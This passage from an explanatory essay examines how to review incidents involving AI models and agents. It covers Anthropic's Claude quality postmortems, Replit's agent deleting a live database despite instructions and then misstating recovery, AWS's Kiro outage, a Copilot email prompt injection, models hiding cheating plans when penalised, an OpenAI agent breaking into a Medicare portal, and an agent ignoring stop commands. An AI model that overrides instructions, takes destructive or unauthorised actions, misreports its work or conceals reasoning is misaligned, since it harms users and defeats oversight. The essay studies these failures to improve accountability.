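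**Labelling where content came from** addresses a different mistake. Wu's system once gave a model a list of new research papers as background for the evening digest, without indicating how they related to the user. The model wrote that the user's own project had just released a new version. Wu now labels each source by how credible it is and requires the model to mark how well supported its claims are. In one job, the kinds of invented reasoning he had targeted became 53 to 92 per cent less frequent. He had also told the model to avoid them, so some of that fall may be a change of wording. A label identifies the source but can't show whether the source's reply was complete.

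Wu's backups to an external disk failed silently for 60 days because macOS by default denies full disk access to programs that cron starts. The silence would have been shorter if his tools had distinguished "nothing found" from "not allowed to look." The tools he used to investigate were under the same restriction, so they returned nothing, and his system recorded this as normal. He ruled out six explanations before he found the denials in the macOS log. His tools now record a denial as a separate result.

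The distinction also affects what an agent should do next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) recommends that an agent stop and tell the user when it lacks permission, whereas a missing file has no single correct response. But an empty result can be misleading even when the agent has full access. When Singh and colleagues asked for clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 violations", which are breaches of American reporting rules, the agent searched for the whole phrase instead of "FDAAA 801", and the database correctly returned no results.

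Deliberately violating a rule shows whether the check for it works. In Wu's system, 67 checks passed for months without testing anything, because the program that ran them looked up their code under the wrong name and got empty text. He discovered this when he violated a new rule on purpose and no alarm went off. He now tests every new check this way. Like other forms of fault injection, this method can't help with problems that nobody has imagined, such as those behind 12 of the audited incidents.

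Wu relies on reading to catch these errors. He spends half an hour a week looking at the system's messages as a user would, and isn't allowed to write code during that time. A language model also reviews each day's output. It has found real problems, but it once reported that a text was cut off when it had only received a sample. A human reader can easily notice that a digest is shallow or missing, but can't tell that a well-written article about a crisis at another company is false without checking whether the crisis happened.

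## Incident reviews of AI models and agents

A language model's answers vary even when it works properly, so users who complain that it has got worse may have run into a fault or may just have had bad luck. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed reviews of such complaints. Both are the company's own accounts, and outsiders can check only small parts of them.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

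Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives this timeline:

- **5 August:** Some short requests to the model Sonnet 4 start going to servers set up for very long texts, which answer them less well. This affects 0.8 per cent of the model's requests.
- **25 and 26 August:** Anthropic installs two more faulty changes. One occasionally puts Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes drops the most probable next word when the model is choosing how to continue.
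- **29 August:** A routine change in how Anthropic spreads requests over its servers sends many more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reaches 16 per cent.
- **2 to 18 September:** Anthropic reverses or repairs the changes, one platform and model at a time.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual mix of positive and negative feedback. The complaints continued and became more frequent, so Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. On 9 September, its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that one of the faults had also affected an older model, Opus 3.

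Complaints were confusing partly because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up requests usually went there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted, and some had many, while the other users saw nothing wrong.

Anthropic's evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks, missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if a stray character breaks a program, the model may see the error message and correct the line, so the task still counts as a success.

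Small effects are also hard to see in a test score. Suppose a model normally passes 80 per cent of 500 tasks, and requests sent to the wrong server fail ten percentage points more often. If 16 per cent of requests are affected, the score drops by 1.6 points. But chance gives the score a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points, so the drop would probably not be detectable in a single run of the test. In early August, when 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong server, the drop would have been 0.08 points.

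Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when its engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers.

The word-choice fault went back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software sometimes lost the most probable word and installed a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a latent condition, a deeper fault in the compiler, which is the program that translates their code into instructions for the chips.

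Anthropic says it has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and that it will run them continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, Anthropic published another review, this time of complaints about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes made in spring 2026:

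| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before each answer, by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper to resume | A bug deleted it again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
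| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter answers | One evaluation fell by 3 per cent |

Only the middle row describes a programming bug. Anthropic made the first change deliberately, explained it to users in the program, and later called it "the wrong tradeoff".

Users again noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. Anthropic started looking into their reports in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problem. Some staff were using a different version of the program than customers were. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause.

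Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction to write less. Anthropic found the 3 per cent fall later, when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of evaluations. It doesn't say how many tasks the evaluation contained. Reliably detecting a fall from 80 to 77 per cent would take about 2,900 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions did the same tasks. If only one evaluation out of many showed a fall, chance could explain it. Reversing the change was still sensible, since shorter answers weren't worth much risk.

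Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public version. It also promised to run evaluations on each model for every change to the instructions, and to introduce changes more gradually when they might make the agent less capable.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* collects outside reactions. Some users suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money and was using shorter waits as an excuse. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from reading code first towards editing it immediately. Her finding fits Anthropic's explanation, though the review doesn't confirm all her claims. Another user pointed out that a person chatting with the agent notices a drop in quality at once, but in an automated process the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

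Both reviews describe several overlapping changes that affected different users at different times, which looked like random variation. In both cases, users supplied the evidence that the evaluations lacked. The 2025 faults were in the servers and the 2026 faults were in the program around the model, so the earlier repairs may not have covered the later faults. But Anthropic had promised in September to introduce more sensitive evaluations, and the April review doesn't mention whether they ran on Claude Code, though a review of a repeated problem should report what became of the previous repairs.

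### A deleted database at Replit

Anthropic could examine its own servers and code, but when an agent damages a customer's system, several parties each hold part of the evidence and may disagree about the cause.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which wrote code from his descriptions in ordinary language. According to SaaStr, on the ninth day the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything, including eleven times in capital letters.

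Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and "panicking" when database queries came back empty. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and recovered it.

People have offered at least four explanations:

- The agent ignored its instructions.
- Replit used the same database for development and for live data. SaaStr considers this the biggest problem.
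- The agent lacked "the proper internal docs", as Replit's head, Amjad Masad, put it in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. That could explain the false statement about restoring the data, though not the deletion.
- Lemkin believed the agent too readily, according to The Stack. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

These explanations are compatible but call for different fixes. Within days, Masad announced separate databases for development and live data, an easier way to restore a project, and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Replit's documentation now describes the two databases. Separating them protects live data regardless of why the agent ran the command, as long as nobody gives the agent access to both. It doesn't make the agent obey an instruction to leave the code alone, and SaaStr still considers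 that problem unsolved.

### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four unnamed people told the Financial Times. The agent chose to delete the whole environment and rebuild it, and the system was down for 13 hours.

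Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a change made by hand. It also said that the incident had affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and that no customer had asked about it. Gizmodo pointed out that no person had made this mistake, though it agreed that a person could have.

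The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Amazon didn't deny that AI tools were involved, but called their involvement a coincidence. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported that the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and that nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires a second person's approval. Narrower permissions, a second approval or a less drastic repair by the agent would each probably have prevented the outage.

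Amazon's own fix is a better guide to the cause than "user error" or "AI", which are both incomplete explanations. The company made review by a colleague mandatory for access to production systems, and this rule applies to every engineer, whether or not they use an agent.

Outsiders can't investigate the question much further. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report. Kiro normally asks for permission before it acts, but the public accounts don't establish whether it asked this time, or who gave the engineer such broad access. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

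*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay, argues that reviews of both cases look for the person who gave an agent too much authority, and proposes asking what that person had approved instead. People approve a task, such as repairing a system, while the software checks individual commands. A series of commands that each look acceptable can still produce a result that nobody approved. Huang's question is useful for reviewers, although Replit's separate databases show that reviewers don't only look for someone to blame.

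### When "the model hallucinated" ends the inquiry

On the old view of human error, an investigation ended once investigators found the person who made the mistake. An incident review can end just as early if reviewers conclude that the model "hallucinated", or made something up. That may be true, but it describes the error and not the fault that produced it. If Replit's agent wrongly ruled out restoring the data because nobody had given it the instructions for doing so, a different model without those instructions could make the same mistake.

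Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include the training, the developer's standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. These errors arise from the other two groups, so a reviewer who stops at "hallucinated" hasn't examined what caused the error.

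Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private information. The assistant mistakenly followed the instructions, but its filters had also failed to block them, and an outsider could put text where the assistant would read it. A company can work on all three problems.

The main objection is that a model isn't an employee. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, and blame doesn't scare it into silence. This is partly right. When Anthropic later showed the code containing the deletion bug to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't, so changing the model can fix the problem. It can also have a much wider effect than replacing one employee, because every copy of the model changes.

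After an AI agent deletes a database, a new model with the same permissions can delete it again. Retraining also has side effects. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. A developer who doesn't know why a model failed may well train it to avoid one symptom and create another.

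The argument for blameless reviews rests on what people know and what fear makes them hide. Its premises apply differently to the model and to the people who build, instruct and supervise it:

| Premise | For the model | For the people around it |
|---|---|---|
| Those closest to an incident know things that no log records | Mostly fails, since a complete log can hold everything the model received and wrote | Holds: an engineer may be the only one who knows why a permission was so broad |
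| Fear of punishment makes them hide these things | Fails as stated, though training can have a similar effect | Holds |
| Unless somebody learns these things, the dangerous conditions remain | Holds | Holds |

Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research that found the similar effect in the middle row. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and in one case this text showed a plan to cheat on a test. Penalising a model for such reasoning during training can lead it to hide the bad behaviour instead of stopping it. This can happen without fear, because the training rewards any behaviour that avoids the penalty. So the advice not to punish an honest account may be worth following for models too, at least where reviewers rely on that account.

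Blame can still discourage people from reporting problems when an incident involves an AI agent. An engineer who reads that an outage was "user error" may hesitate to mention that an agent has broader access than it should. It is also still useful to ask how an action made sense at the time, which for a model means asking what text and tools it had at that moment.

### The records a review needs

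Ezell and colleagues name three kinds of evidence: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, had already proposed such logs and noted that investigators may have to combine those of several agents. In the Replit case, these records could answer questions that Lemkin's screenshots can't:

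| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Was the instruction to change nothing still in the text the model received when it ran the deletion? | The complete input to the model at that step |
| Why did the database queries come back empty? | The tool's replies and the state of the database beforehand |
| Which databases could the agent change? | The tool's permissions |
| Did the agent have instructions for restoring data? | The documentation supplied to it |
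| Had an update changed the agent's behaviour? | The exact version and a log of changes |

An agent can lose an instruction it was given. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped this condition, and the agent began deleting emails. A reviewer who concluded that the agent had ignored its instructions would look for the fault in the model, but at least one fault was in the software that selects the text the model receives.

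Incident reports can't include full logs and documentation, because logs contain private conversations and documentation contains trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest that a report include the version, the tools and a redacted log, while the developer keeps the complete records for investigators who ask. In 2025, however, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and up to two years after a detected violation of its rules, and some business customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If a silent failure was discovered after two months, investigators could therefore have no log to examine. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents doing riskier work, such as handling money.

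Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for incident reviews, since they mostly rely on news articles. One entry, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), was written by an AI system and reports permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. The databases can give a rough idea of what kinds of incidents people report, but they seldom explain why the incidents happened.

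### Reruns and explanations

With complete records, investigators can try to run the agent again from just before the incident. They need the same model version, tools, files, and settings. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the seed, the number that starts the random sequence.

Even then the event may not recur. The model picks most words at random from a range of likely ones, and a different word early on can lead to a different command later. Keeping the settings constant helps, but Anthropic's compiler fault depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

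A harmless rerun is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe. An agent that deletes nothing in 100 reruns could still delete something in up to about 3 per cent of such situations, because an agent with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance (0.97^100) of deleting nothing in 100 reruns. That rate would be far too high for a company with thousands of customers.

Investigators can rerun a model that has no knowledge of how the incident ended, and change one condition at a time. They can't do this with an engineer who remembers the outage. For example, they could include Replit's restore instructions in half the runs and see whether the model makes the false statement less often. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was a small experiment of this kind.

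Asking the agent what happened is much less reliable. The model generates its answer as new text based on the conversation so far, including the user's accusation. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, but there is no evidence that this is why it ran the command. In the same conversation, it was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data, a claim he could check.

Reasoning an agent wrote before it acted is better evidence, because it can't be a response to the outcome. But Ezell and colleagues warn that such text doesn't always match the process that produced the action. The text may also be missing. While the deletion bug was active, Claude Code kept working without the earlier reasoning behind its edits. Anyone who asked it to explain one of those edits could have received only a reconstruction.

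When reviewing an incident involving an AI agent, reviewers should read the log first and treat the agent's explanation as a hypothesis to test. Allspaw advises the opposite order for people, hearing their accounts before showing them any records, but an agent has no separate memory that the records could distort.

### Detected in August, disclosed in September

An agent can also cause trouble in a system whose owner doesn't know that the agent exists. In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research public spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released to parliament,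 in Australian time:

- **19 June:** The agent gets into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours later.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the portal has a security hole.

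The time to detect was at most 54 days. **Time to disclose** runs from detection until whoever knows of a failure tells the people affected. Here it was at least 29 days. The distinction matters because OpenAI could restrain its own agents from August on, but only Services Australia could fix the flaw in the portal, and for the agency the failure stayed silent until it read the email. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have shortened only the time to detect.

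OpenAI explained the delay as "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, since a false warning wastes the recipient's time. But Services Australia confirmed the hole within two working days of starting its own checks, so an early warning marked as unconfirmed would probably have been more useful than a late one.

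In November, the Australian government accepted recommendations that include compulsory reporting of such incidents within a fixed time. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. American pilots get similar protection for reporting within ten days. This protection also avoids giving companies a reason not to look for incidents, which they would have if the deadline ran from the moment of detection and every report led to punishment.

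OpenAI found the Medicare access only because it searched for it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* says the search covered billions of runs and began after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI did its own review of the Hugging Face attack, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, also published reports in August. METR's investigation used transcripts of the agents' runs.

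### Agents on call

Some companies now use agents to respond to incidents as well. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that teams set their alert thresholds high because waking an engineer is disruptive. If an agent investigates first, a team can run thousands of checks and follow up weak signals, such as requests that have become 3 per cent slower. The agent would fix what it can and call a person for the rest. Tane is building a company on this idea, so he has an interest in it, but catching silent failures does require more attention to weak signals.

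The available examples also come from companies that sell agents. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, a colleague of the engineer on duty, rather than the agent, noticed that about 44 tests had silently stopped running. Claude then traced the failure to a feature that somebody had switched on that morning.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that runs on Kiro, the tool involved in the December outage. One Sunday at 2:33 a.m., an alarm reported that answers from an AI model were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with links to the queries behind each claim, and the engineer on call decided what to do. The agent has read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts, and 96.9 per cent of its tool calls only read data. Somarouthu describes a failure of the system that stores lessons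 from earlier cases, but does not report how often the agent's diagnoses are wrong.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many incidents well. He worries about the exceptional incident, in which an agent with permission to make repairs meets a problem too complex for it, tries to fix it anyway and makes it worse. Engineers join late and have to understand both the original failure and everything the agent has done since, perhaps while it keeps trying. He thinks more capable models may not help, because their behaviour could become harder for people to predict. He offers no data for this forecast, but the December outage at AWS already fits part of it, if the Financial Times is right.

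Tane and Hochstein disagree mostly about repairs. An agent with read-only access can't delete an environment, but it can still mislead a tired engineer with a plausible diagnosis, or cause a silent failure by dismissing a real alarm as false. Tane himself suggests starting with read access and one noisy alert, and comparing the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. There may be no serious incident in those two weeks, so a team should also inject some faults.

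Before engineers give an agent permission to make repairs, they need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on it following instructions. The researcher at Meta whose agent was deleting her emails told it several times from her phone to stop, but it went on deleting until she shut down the program.
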